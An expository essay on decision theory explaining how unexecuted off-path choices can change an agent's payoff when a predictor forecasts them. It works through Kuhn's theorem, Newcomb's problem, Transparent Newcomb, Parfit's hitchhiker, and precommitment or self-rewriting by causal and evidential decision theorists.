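# Off-path choices and predictors: how choices an agent never carries out can change its payoff

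## How a choice that is never carried out can change a payoff

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Game theory studies the same question when the result also depends on other agents' choices. Both fields describe an agent partly by what it would do in situations that may never arise. For example, a chess player may prepare a reply to an opening that the opponent never plays, or a shopkeeper may plan to cut prices in response to a rival who never arrives. These planned responses are called off-path choices because the situations that would trigger them never occur.

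An off-path choice usually doesn't affect an agent's payoff. In a game, for example, a planned reply to a move that nobody makes doesn't affect who wins. But an off-path choice can change the payoff if a predictor forecasts it and acts on the forecast. The predictor may be a perceptive person, a machine that simulates the agent's reasoning, or the nearly infallible being in philosophers' thought experiments. If the predictor pays agents according to what they would do in situations that never arise, two agents can behave identically and receive different amounts. In the standard thought experiments, an act that the agent never performs can be worth a million dollars.

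The arithmetic of these cases is fairly uncontroversial, but philosophers dispute whether the extra money gives the agent any reason to choose differently. Some think that when the agent chooses, it should consider only the options still open to it. Others think it should settle on the best overall plan beforehand and keep to it. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary from game theory.

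### Trees, strategies and the path of play

Game theorists draw a game with successive moves as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each branching point, or node, belongs to a player or to chance, such as a coin flip or die roll, and each branch leading out of a node is an action. Payoffs are at the ends of the final branches. A player does not always know which node the play has reached. In a card game, for example, she cannot see her opponent's hand, so many nodes look the same to her. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) defines an *information set* as the nodes that look the same to the player who must move, and which are therefore a single situation from her point of view.

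A *strategy*, or *policy*, is a complete rule that gives an action for every information set the player could face, including those her own earlier choices rule out. In an example from Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a player picks a or b at the root and may get a second move, g or h, only if she picked b. She has four strategies: (a, g), (a, h), (b, g) and (b, h). The first two look like the same plan, since a player who picks a never gets to choose between g and h. Bonanno gives reasons for keeping both. The player might play b by mistake, she might be writing instructions for someone else who could make that mistake, or the strategy might describe the other player's belief about what she would do. A predictor is an extreme case of another party with such a belief.

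The *path of play* is the sequence of situations and actions that occurs when every player carries out a strategy. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), a combination of strategies, one per player, reaches a node if the node lies on the path that the players' actions and the moves of chance produce. It reaches an information set if it reaches at least one node in that set. Off-path choices are those a strategy prescribes for situations that are not on the path of play.

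### The ordinary rule

If we fix what all the other players would do and how chance moves, then any two strategies for the agent that agree at every information set one of them reaches give the same payoff. Both strategies start at the root of the tree. Wherever another player or chance moves, the move is the same because it is fixed. Wherever the agent moves, play has reached that information set, so the two strategies agree there and lead to the same next node. Both strategies therefore follow the same path to the same ending and payoff, even if they disagree at information sets off that path.

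In Bonanno's example, the rule produces two identical rows in the payoff table. Against the other player's four strategies, (a, g) and (a, h) both give payoffs of 2, 2, 0 and 0.

The general result is a theorem of Harold Kuhn, which Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) state in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*. Two strategies of a player are *behaviorally equivalent* if they allow the same information sets of that player to be reached and prescribe the same actions at them. They are *realization-equivalent* if, for each combination of the other players' strategies, both lead to the same final node. Kuhn proved that strategies are equivalent in one sense exactly when they are equivalent in the other. Behaviorally equivalent strategies therefore always give the same payoff. This holds for any assignment of payoffs to the final nodes, because the proof does not use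 payoffs.

All of this depends on holding the other players' strategies fixed. Bonanno discusses a monopolist who makes $5 million a year as long as nobody else enters the market. A possible entrant makes $1 million elsewhere if she stays out. If she enters, the monopolist can start a price war that leaves both with nothing, or share the market at $2 million each. If she expects a price war and stays out, the monopolist keeps its $5 million because of a war that never takes place. But the threat raises the monopolist's payoff only by changing her strategy, so this is not a counterexample. If her strategy is fixed at staying out, the monopolist makes $5 million whether or not it would have fought. Nothing in the game tree lets the monopolist's choice change her strategy, since she moves first and can act only on what she believes. Bonanno thinks she should disregard the threat, because once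 she had entered, the monopolist would not want to carry it out.

### A payment that depends on the whole strategy

In an ordinary game tree, the other players can respond only to what they observe of the play so far. A predictor can also respond to what the agent would have done at a node that play never reached. Let *s* be the agent's strategy, *t* what the other party does, and *u*(*s*, *t*) the agent's payoff. Kuhn's theorem concerns pairs of strategies *s* and *s′* for which *u*(*s*, *t*) = *u*(*s′*, *t*) for every *t*. With a predictor in the game, *t* is a function of the agent's strategy, *g*(*s*), and the agent earns *u*(*s*, *g*(*s*)). Two strategies that are equivalent in Kuhn's sense can therefore earn different payoffs, because *g*(*s*) and *g*(*s′*) can differ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the two strategies against the same *t*.

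The smallest example has one player and two choices. The agent first picks L, which ends the game, or R. After R, it picks a or b, and the game ends. Battigalli and colleagues use a tree of this shape for their simplest pair of equivalent strategies. L pays $10, R followed by a pays $5, and R followed by b pays nothing. A predictor who forecasts perfectly also pays the agent $100 if it would pick b after R.

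| Strategy | What happens | Payoff from the tree | Payment from the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L, a) | L | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| (L, b) | L | $10 | $100 | $110 |
| (R, a) | R, then a | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| (R, b) | R, then b | $0 | $100 | $100 |

An agent with the strategy (L, a) and an agent with the strategy (L, b) both pick L and stop, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. The second agent ends up $100 richer because its strategy includes b, which neither agent ever picks. The strategy (L, b) is the best in the table, even though picking b would lose the agent $5 if it ever reached the choice between a and b. By then, the predictor would already have paid or withheld the money.

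The ordinary rule applies again if we redraw the game so that the agent makes a single opening move, with one branch for each of its four strategies, while the predictor watches. (L, a) and (L, b) are then different actions at the root, which every path goes through, so the rule allows their payoffs to differ. But the redrawn tree describes an agent that chooses its entire strategy at once, in view of the predictor, before anything else has happened. Philosophers dispute whether an agent in the middle of the game should think of itself as being in that position, and redrawing the tree does not settle the dispute.

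### Payments, paths and coins

In the game with L and R, the forecast adds money without changing the path. A forecast can also determine which path occurs. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they are in town. A traveller who would refuse therefore never reaches the town where he would have refused. A forecast can also concern a branch that chance could have taken but did not. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands one way, rewards agents who would have handed over money if it had landed the other way.

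The phrase "off-path" tends to blur the difference between a choice that an agent happened not to face and one that it had no chance of facing. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, every agent has an even chance of facing the demand for money, so how it would respond affects its expected payoff even without a predictor. Under the strategy (L, b), the agent has no chance of facing the choice between a and b, which comes only after R. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* counts an information set as reached whenever the strategies give it a probability above zero. By that standard, the demand for money counts as reached until the coin lands the other way, while the choice between a and b is never reached by an agent that plays L.

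Game theorists remove such zeros by assuming that a player's hand may tremble, so that every action has at least some small probability, and then letting that probability shrink towards zero. This procedure yields the *trembling-hand perfect* equilibria described in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*. Suppose an agent that means to play L plays R by mistake once in a hundred games. Picking b instead of a then costs it $5 in that one game, or five cents a game on average, while the predictor pays $100 every time. Trembles therefore give b a real cost, but one far too small to make it a bad bargain for an agent that judges its strategy as a whole.

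### Newcomb's problem

The predictor in most of this literature is based on the one in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has already made her prediction and left. The question is whether the agent should take one box or both.

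The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about this case. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it has observed. Learning that it had taken only box B would be better news than learning that it had taken both. If it takes only box B, the million is in the box with a probability of 99%, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it takes both, the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So a follower of EDT takes only box B.

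*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. Let *p* be the probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

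If *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed and *a* is an act, EDT picks the act that maximises E(*V* | *x*, *a*), the ordinary conditional expectation. CDT picks the act that maximises E(*V* | *x*, do(*a*)). The notation do(*a*), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to *a*, recalculating everything the act causes, and leaving the rest of the world as it was. Conditioning on the act changes the probabilities of what box B contains, but do(*a*) does not, because the act doesn't cause the contents.

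The two sides can also be seen as disagreeing about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), which builds a theory of games on perfect prediction, assumes that the predictor is right and would still have been right if the player had chosen differently. On that assumption, if a player who takes one box had taken both, box B would have been empty. Defenders of taking both boxes hold that the contents of box B would have been the same. Philosophers remain divided, with 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey favouring both boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

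One-boxers win more on average even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. If she is right with probability *r* about either kind of agent, taking one box is worth more on average when (2*r* − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, or when *r* is above 50.05%. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem to test learning programs, under the heading of "policy dependence". The predictor reads the probability *p* with which the program's policy takes one box and, at accuracy α, predicts one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This probability equals *p* at α = 1 and is one half at α = 0.5, whatever the policy. The small prize in that test was one tenth the size of the large one, and the better choice switched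 at an accuracy of 0.55, matching the general formula.

Newcomb's problem contains no off-path choice. The agent has one information set, because the opaque box looks the same full or empty, and the predictor forecasts an act that the agent then performs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a variant, Newcomb's Revenge, that does depend on an off-path choice. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent *would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem*, and has left it empty if the agent would take one. An agent facing the Revenge may never meet Newcomb's problem. Two agents can take both boxes in the Revenge, with the same movements and for the same reasons, and one leaves with $1,001,000 and the other with $1,000 because they would choose differently in Newcomb's problem. The structure is the same as in the game with L and R, on a larger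 scale. The case also shows that a predictor can reward a disposition to take both boxes as easily as a disposition to take one. Schwarz devised it to answer the claim that one-boxers do better in general.

### Transparent Newcomb

The most useful case for studying off-path choices is a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006). Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before it decides whether to also take the $1,000 in the small one. It therefore has two information sets, "the large box is full" and "the large box is empty", and four strategies.

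The predictor's rule now needs more care than before, because some agents make it impossible for her to fill the large box exactly when the agent will take only that box. For example, an agent might take both boxes if it sees that the large one is full, but only the large one if it sees that it is empty. If she fills the large box, the agent takes both, so she should have left it empty. If she leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box, so she should have filled it. To avoid this circularity, she has to predict what the agent would do in a *specified* situation, and there are two obvious candidates.

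Under rule A, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. This is the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Under rule B, she fills the large box if the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one *empty*, which means walking away with nothing. With a perfect predictor the four strategies come out like this:

| Strategy | Large box under rule A | Agent earns | Large box under rule B | Agent earns |
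|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box, whether the large one is full or empty | full | $1,000,000 | full | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box if the large one is full, take both if it is empty | full | $1,000,000 | empty | $1,000 |
| Take both if the large box is full, leave the small one if it is empty | empty | $0 | full | $1,001,000 |
| Take both, whether the large box is full or empty | empty | $1,000 | empty | $1,000 |

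Under rule B, the agent that gets the most money is one that would leave the small box if the large one were empty and take both if it were full. The predictor foresees that this agent would leave the small box if the large one were empty, so it fills the large one. The agent sees a million dollars, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,001,000. A second agent, which differs only in that it would also take both boxes if the large one were empty, finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000. Both agents take both boxes, but the first gets $1,000,000 more because of a choice it never carries out, which is to leave with nothing if the large box is empty.

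Under Rule A, by contrast, the agent that leaves the small box on seeing a full large one does face that choice, and it gives up a visible $1,000 in return for having found the large box full. The off-path choice belongs to the agent that always takes both boxes. It would take both if the large box were full, but the predictor's forecast ensures that it never sees a full one. That choice lowers the agent's payoff even though the agent never carries it out.

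The table also shows that a predictor does not make every off-path choice matter. An agent that would leave the small box on seeing the large one full earns $1,000,000 under rule A, whatever it would do on seeing the large one empty. The predictor does not respond to that part of the agent's strategy, so the ordinary rule still holds there. Whether an unexecuted choice can affect the payoff therefore depends on which unexecuted choice the predictor forecasts.

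CDT and EDT give different answers when the large box is opaque but the same answer when it is transparent, because an agent that has seen the box's contents learns nothing more about them from its own act. Yudkowsky and Soares show that under rule A, if the large box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, whether the agent conditions on the act or intervenes on it. If the large box is empty, the values are $1,000 and $0. EDT needs a small allowance for error here, because an agent cannot condition on an act with zero probability. Followers of either theory take both boxes whether the large box is full or empty, so with a competent predictor they get $1,000 under either rule.

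#### An imperfect predictor

If the predictor is imperfect, the payoffs become averages. Suppose the agent follows rule A and takes both boxes whenever it finds the large one empty, which no instruction forbids at that point. It still has to choose what to do when the large box is full. Let *r* be the probability that the predictor forecasts this choice correctly, whichever choice it is.

If the agent would take one box from a full pair, the predictor gets it right with probability *r*, fills the large box, and the agent collects $1,000,000. Otherwise the large box is empty, and the agent takes both for $1,000. The average is

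1,000,000*r* + 1,000(1 − *r*).

If the agent would take both boxes from a full pair, a correct forecast leaves it with an empty large box and $1,000, and a mistaken one hands it $1,001,000. The average is

1,000*r* + 1,001,000(1 − *r*).

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives 1,999,000*r* − 1,000,000. This is positive when *r* is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05% of the opaque problem because the agent now takes the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left the box empty.

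At an accuracy of 99% the two averages are $990,010 and $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes on finding the large one empty, and get averages of $990,000 + $10*q* and $10,010 + $990*q* (a misprint in the paper garbles the $10,010). The first average is far larger for any value of *q*.

These are averages over all possible outcomes, taken before the agent has seen the boxes, which philosophers call an *ex ante* assessment. Judged *ex post*, after the agent has seen that the large box is full, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Philosophers writing about Transparent Newcomb mostly argue about which question an agent should ask when the boxes are in front of it.

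When the predictor can make errors, a situation that did not arise in a particular game may still have been possible. Under rule B with a perfect predictor, an agent with the winning strategy never faces an empty large box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent faces one in a hundred games on average, and it then has to leave the $1,000 behind and get nothing. Its average payoff falls from $1,001,000 to $990,990, compared with $11,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes. Most of the fall comes from the missing million in that one game, and the abandoned $1,000 accounts for only $10 of it. That average loss is very small compared with the benefit of the strategy, but an agent facing an empty box has to give up the whole $1,000, and the benefit comes in the games where the predictor was right.

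### Straight and counterfactual predictors

Stuart Armstrong, who writes on decision theory, sorts these cases by what the predictor needs to know. A *straight* predictor knows what will happen and makes no visible change to the agent's situation based on that knowledge. It may make a hidden change, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does when she fills a closed box. A *counterfactual* predictor knows what the agent would do in a situation that may not be the real one. The predictors in Transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging are all counterfactual.

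With a straight predictor, the order of events hardly affects the payoffs. They would be the same if the agent chose first and the predictor then filled the opaque box to match. Newcomb's problem is still hard, as CDT's troubles with it show, but it follows the ordinary rule about off-path choices. If the agent cannot see the predictor's response before it has finished choosing, then its strategy and the fixed moves of everyone else are enough to determine which information sets it reaches. Two strategies that agree at all of those sets produce the same acts, so a straight predictor who is never wrong makes the same forecast about both, and both earn the same amount.

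Once the agent can see what the predictor has done, we can no longer reorder the events in that way. The agent's choice depends on what it sees, which depends on the forecast, so the predictor has to forecast a choice in a situation that she may then prevent. In Transparent Newcomb under rule A, she forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and only that determines whether the agent sees it full. An agent that would take one box does see it full, so her forecast looks like an ordinary prediction of what it will do. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the large box full, so her forecast is about a choice that it never makes.

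## The view that only the options still open matter

In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor makes her forecast before the agent looks at the boxes. On the most common view of rational choice, that forecast no longer matters when the agent chooses. The agent should compare the options it still has by what can follow from each, and take the best. What it would have done in some other situation may explain why its options are poor, but gives it no reason to prefer one to another. Game theorists use a version of this view to decide which threats a player should believe, and many philosophers defend it as part of what it means to choose.

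### Backward induction and subgame perfection

*Backward induction* solves a game tree by starting with the last choices, where every action leads straight to a payoff, and finding the best action for whoever moves there. It then replaces each of those choices with the payoffs from the best action, moves one step up the tree, and repeats this until it reaches the root. In the monopolist example, the last choice is whether the monopolist fights or shares the market if the rival enters. The monopolist would rather share, so the rival, one step earlier, compares $2 million from entering with $1 million from staying out, and enters.

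The plan to start a price war can nevertheless be part of a *Nash equilibrium*, the most familiar solution concept in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If the monopolist plans a price war and the rival stays out, the rival would lose by entering, and the monopolist could not earn more with any other plan.

The German economist Reinhard Selten added a stricter requirement in 1965. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that begins at a single node and that the players could play as a separate game. A combination of strategies is *subgame perfect* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The monopolist's response to entry is a subgame, and a price war is not the best choice in it, so the threat does not meet the requirement. Selten explained in *Reexamination of the Perfectness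 Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that he had wanted to exclude this kind of behaviour in unreached subgames. He also found that his requirement left some problems in unreached parts of the tree unsolved, and he proposed trembling-hand equilibrium to deal with them. Other game theorists have since applied backward induction in other ways. Pimienta and Shen show that three of the best-known concepts, perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium, coincide in all but exceptional games.

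Game theorists call a threat or promise *credible* if the player would want to carry it out when the time came. In the game with L and R, backward induction gives L at the root and action a after R, so (L, b) is not subgame perfect.

The predictor who pays $100 to an agent that would pick b does not change this reasoning, since a choice after R comes too late to affect her payment. The agent therefore doesn't get the $100. Someone who holds that only open options matter can accept this result. The agent would be better off if it were the kind that picks b, but if it had to choose between a and b, it would have no reason to pick b.

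### When the agent can see the boxes

The philosophical argument starts from a definition of rational choice. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno calls a choice rational if, according to the agent's beliefs, no other feasible action would lead to an outcome the agent prefers. An agent in front of an empty large box has two feasible actions. Taking the small box leads to $1,000, and leaving it leads to nothing. Neither action leads to a million dollars, so the agent cannot choose that outcome.

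This definition alone does not restrict what an agent may believe about the effects of its choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Bonanno points out that a player might believe the other will match her choice, in which case cooperating is optimal given her beliefs. Game theorists who think she would be making a mistake add the condition that a player who imagines choosing differently must hold fixed her beliefs about what the other player may be doing, since neither player's choice can influence the other's. One-boxers in the original Newcomb's problem reject a condition of this kind.

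If the large box is transparent, the agent doesn't need that condition, because it can see what the box contains. EDT agrees with CDT here because it takes this observation into account. Once the agent has seen that the large box is empty, neither act can be evidence that it contains a million, so followers of both theories take the small box.

Suppose the large box is empty because an assistant forgot to fill it. Hardly anyone would then leave the $1,000 behind. The agent has the same two options, with the same outcomes, as it would if a predictor had left the box empty on purpose. On this view, a difference in history should change the agent's choice only if it can still affect what happens next.

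Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this view with a blackmail case. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain he will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. A man known to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but this man already has been, and in Schwarz's words, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz admits that this is not much of an argument against someone who thinks the man should refuse, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

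### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known case against the view comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he has the money. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also *never self-denying*, Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

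Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online encyclopedia article, gives an example with higher stakes. The traveller is about to die of thirst, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies the facial expressions that reveal lies. Ekman asks whether the traveller can honestly say he will pay $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach town. Suppose the traveller values rescue at $1,000,000 and being left in the desert at zero. In town, paying leaves him with $999,000 and refusing leaves him with $1,000,000, so if he reasons by backward induction, he refuses. Ekman expects this and leaves him behind, so he gets zero.

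Followers of CDT and EDT would both refuse to pay once in town, but for different reasons. The follower of CDT sees that nothing he does there can put him back in the desert. The follower of EDT already knows he is safe, so paying would bring him no further good news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so both die in the desert.

The driver doesn't need to be perfect. Let *r* be the probability that he reads the traveller correctly, whichever kind of traveller he meets. A traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability *r* and on average ends up with

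999,000*r*.

A traveller who would refuse gets a lift only when the driver misreads him, which is worth

1,000,000(1 − *r*).

The first amount exceeds the second by 1,999,000*r* − 1,000,000, the same expression as in Transparent Newcomb with an imperfect predictor, so the threshold is again about 50.03%. At 99% accuracy, the traveller who would pay averages $989,010 and the one who would refuse averages $10,000. Both figures are $1,000 lower than those for the corresponding agents in Transparent Newcomb. For agents that take both boxes when the large one is empty, the hitchhiker's problem is Transparent Newcomb under rule A with $1,000 subtracted from every outcome and a rescue in place of the full box.

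Parfit argues that the traveller cannot decide, in the desert, to keep his promise, even though this decision would save him, because nobody can decide to do something that he knows he will not do. If the traveller knows that he never acts against his own interest, he knows that he will refuse to pay in town. To decide to pay, he would have to believe that he will have become willing to act against his own interest by then, and the driver will trust that belief only if it is true.

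The traveller may choose perfectly every time and still do badly, because the harm comes from his disposition. Parfit contrasts him with a thief who steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught, and often ends up in prison. The thief keeps misjudging what is best for himself, so his failures don't count against the principle he is trying to follow.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit uses the desert case to examine what he calls the Self-interest Theory, which he later criticises on other grounds. According to this theory, it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. The theory also applies to the act of changing one's own motives. The traveller would be better off if he were trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so is worse for him. If he can make himself trustworthy, it would be irrational not to. If he succeeds, he will reach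 town and pay, and according to the theory, paying will be irrational. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*.

Parfit argues that there is no contradiction in saying that a motive is rational to acquire, and irrational to get rid of, while the acts that come from it are irrational. His main example is a robbery, for which he borrows an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe. Opening it would not make the family safer, because the robber might kill them all to avoid being identified. The owner takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, and he begs the robber to go on hurting the people he loves. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, even though it makes the owner act irrationally.

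The drug makes the owner incapable of reasoning, while a traveller who pays in town is thinking clearly, so someone could accept what Parfit says about the robbery and reject what he says about the traveller. His second example is closer to the traveller's situation. Two people share an island, and one makes the other his slave by threatening him with a bomb. The master always carries out his threats. The slave then makes himself always ignore threats, and lets his master see the change. Threatening him is no longer worthwhile, so he is free. But one day the master forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. The man refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and both die. Parfit thinks that it was rational to acquire the disposition and irrational to refuse.

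David Gauthier disagreed with this approach, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. He later allowed an agent to abandon a disposition once it had turned out to make his life worse, which would excuse the man on the island from refusing. Parfit (2001) replies in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* by changing the story. Suppose that ignoring threats had already saved the man's life, so acquiring the disposition was good for him on the whole, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit argues that it still makes no sense for the man to die over a coconut just because the disposition once saved him.

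This version is a problem for anyone who thinks that a good disposition makes every act that comes from it rational. It is a weaker argument that the traveller should refuse to pay, because the man on the island loses everything by acting on his disposition, while the traveller gives up a thousandth of what he has gained. The traveller could also have a different reason to pay. Parfit thinks it may well be rational to keep a promise even when doing so makes one worse off. He denies only that the usefulness of being trustworthy is enough to show this.

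He also points out that Gauthier and a follower of the Self-interest Theory would both have the traveller make himself trustworthy, if he can. They disagree only about whether he acts rationally when he later pays. This matters in practice if the traveller can override his disposition once he is in town. A traveller who thinks that paying would be irrational, and who will act on that thought if he can, has not become trustworthy, and the driver will see it in his face.

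### Binding oneself in advance

Someone who thinks that only open options matter can still change which options will be open. The simplest way is to sign a contract. If refusing to pay in town would cost the traveller $5,000 in damages and court fees, then refusing leaves him with $995,000 and paying leaves him with $999,000. He would pay, and the driver can see that he would, so backward induction now leads to a rescue. The contract changes the payoffs at the later choice, so he never has to act against his own interest.

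If the driver is never wrong, the traveller gets nothing without such a contract and $999,000 with one, so in the desert he should be willing to pay almost $999,000 for a contract that obliges him to pay $1,000. If the driver misreads him and he reaches town without having signed anything, he should keep the $1,000. Both recommendations follow from CDT, and they are consistent because signing the contract causes the rescue and paying in town does not.

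If there is no court to enforce a contract, the agent can try to change itself. Parfit mentions forming new habits, changing one's work, and reading certain books. He also considers people who could not keep a promise that would leave them worse off unless they believed it was rational to keep it. They might have to hire hypnotists to give them this belief and then make them forget why they had it, since few people can go on believing something that they remember adopting because it was useful. Parfit argues that it could be rational to acquire the belief this way, and that the belief could still be false. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's deterrence cases raise the same difficulty for intentions, because in them a country gains by intending a retaliation that it would have no reason to carry out.

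Schwarz prefers to change what the agent cares about. If the man facing blackmail is so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with the blackmailer than give in, refusing is his best option given his values. A capable blackmailer will foresee this and leave him alone. A traveller who minds breaking his word more than he minds losing $1,000 will likewise pay in town. Parfit would count this payment as irrational if it still made the traveller's life go worse, but a causal decision theorist need not, because CDT judges options by the values the agent has when it chooses. Schwarz says that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would give it CDT and make it care about what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

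### Forecasts made before the change

All of these measures work by causing the forecast to change, so the agent has to take them before the predictor examines it. This timing matters most for an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. Suppose a CDT agent can do so on Tuesday and will play Transparent Newcomb twice at the end of the week, both times under rule A and with a perfect predictor. The first predictor examined the agent on Monday and has already prepared her boxes. The second will examine it on Wednesday. The agent has not looked at any of the boxes.

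In the second game, the new procedure will affect the forecast. If the rule is to leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full, the predictor will fill the large box and the agent will get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The CDT agent therefore includes that rule for the second game. In the first game, the agent treats the contents of the boxes as settled. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more if the large one is full and no less if it is empty, so the agent writes an exception for the first game under which its successor takes both.

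Monday's predictor foresaw the exception and left her large box empty. The agent earns $1,000 in the first game and $1,000,000 in the second, for a total of $1,001,000. An agent whose Tuesday rewrite was going to leave out the exception would have earned $2,000,000.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this kind of successor. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined it after the change, and two boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what that agent would build. The successor will therefore always treat the moment when the CDT agent wrote the new procedure as a dividing line, and so will any agents it goes on to build.

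An EDT agent can still gain by rewriting itself after the predictor has examined it, when it is too late for a CDT agent, but only if it hasn't yet looked at the boxes. On Tuesday, before looking, it would regard a decision to rewrite itself without the exception as good news about Monday's forecast, so it would do so and collect the million in both games. Once it has seen that Monday's large box is empty, rewriting itself can no longer be good news about the contents.

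Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same pattern with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. CDT therefore recommends reprogramming the agent to defect if the chance comes after the copying. If the chance comes before the copying, the copy will inherit any change, so even CDT recommends making the agent cooperate.

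In their blackmail case, a researcher has obtained the source code of a program that trades on the stock market, and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She also has a computer virus that, once released, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the program would pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so she releases it. A program that would refuse never receives the demand, so it saves $100 million through a refusal it never has to carry out.

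If the CDT agent can rewrite itself before the researcher gets its code, it can make itself refuse and avoid the blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein also consider a harder version, in which she takes the code first. The agent then reasons that nothing it does to itself can affect what she has already learned, so neither it nor any successor it would build will refuse. The researcher can work this out from the original code, and she gets her $100 million.

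### Should a theory recommend itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that this behaviour shows a defect in CDT. They expect following the correct theory of rational choice to be rational by that theory's own standard. By CDT's standard, however, a follower who expects to meet predictors should stop using the theory in future cases but keep using it in those already under way. They also object that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and sometimes money. A traveller whose car breaks down without warning may have neither a contract nor a hypnotist available.

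Parfit answers that a theory can be *self-effacing* without being wrong. If everyone who believed the Self-interest Theory would be better off believing something else, its followers should try to change their beliefs, and eventually nobody might believe it. But their goal under the theory is to make their lives go as well as possible, and they would achieve this by giving up the theory. If they keep believing it and suffer as a result, they have failed to follow it. Parfit compares them to a patient who dies after ignoring his doctor's good advice to move to a healthier climate. It would be simpler if following the best theory of rationality also meant believing it, but Parfit sees no reason to assume that the truth is simple.

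CDT's advice to adopt another theory also does not show that the other theory is correct. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier started from the Self-interest Theory, showed that its followers would benefit from believing his theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true. But the two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendations are not evidence for anything. The same reasoning applies to a CDT agent that programs its successor to take one box. The agent has a good causal reason to build such a successor, but that does not imply that taking one box is the rational choice.

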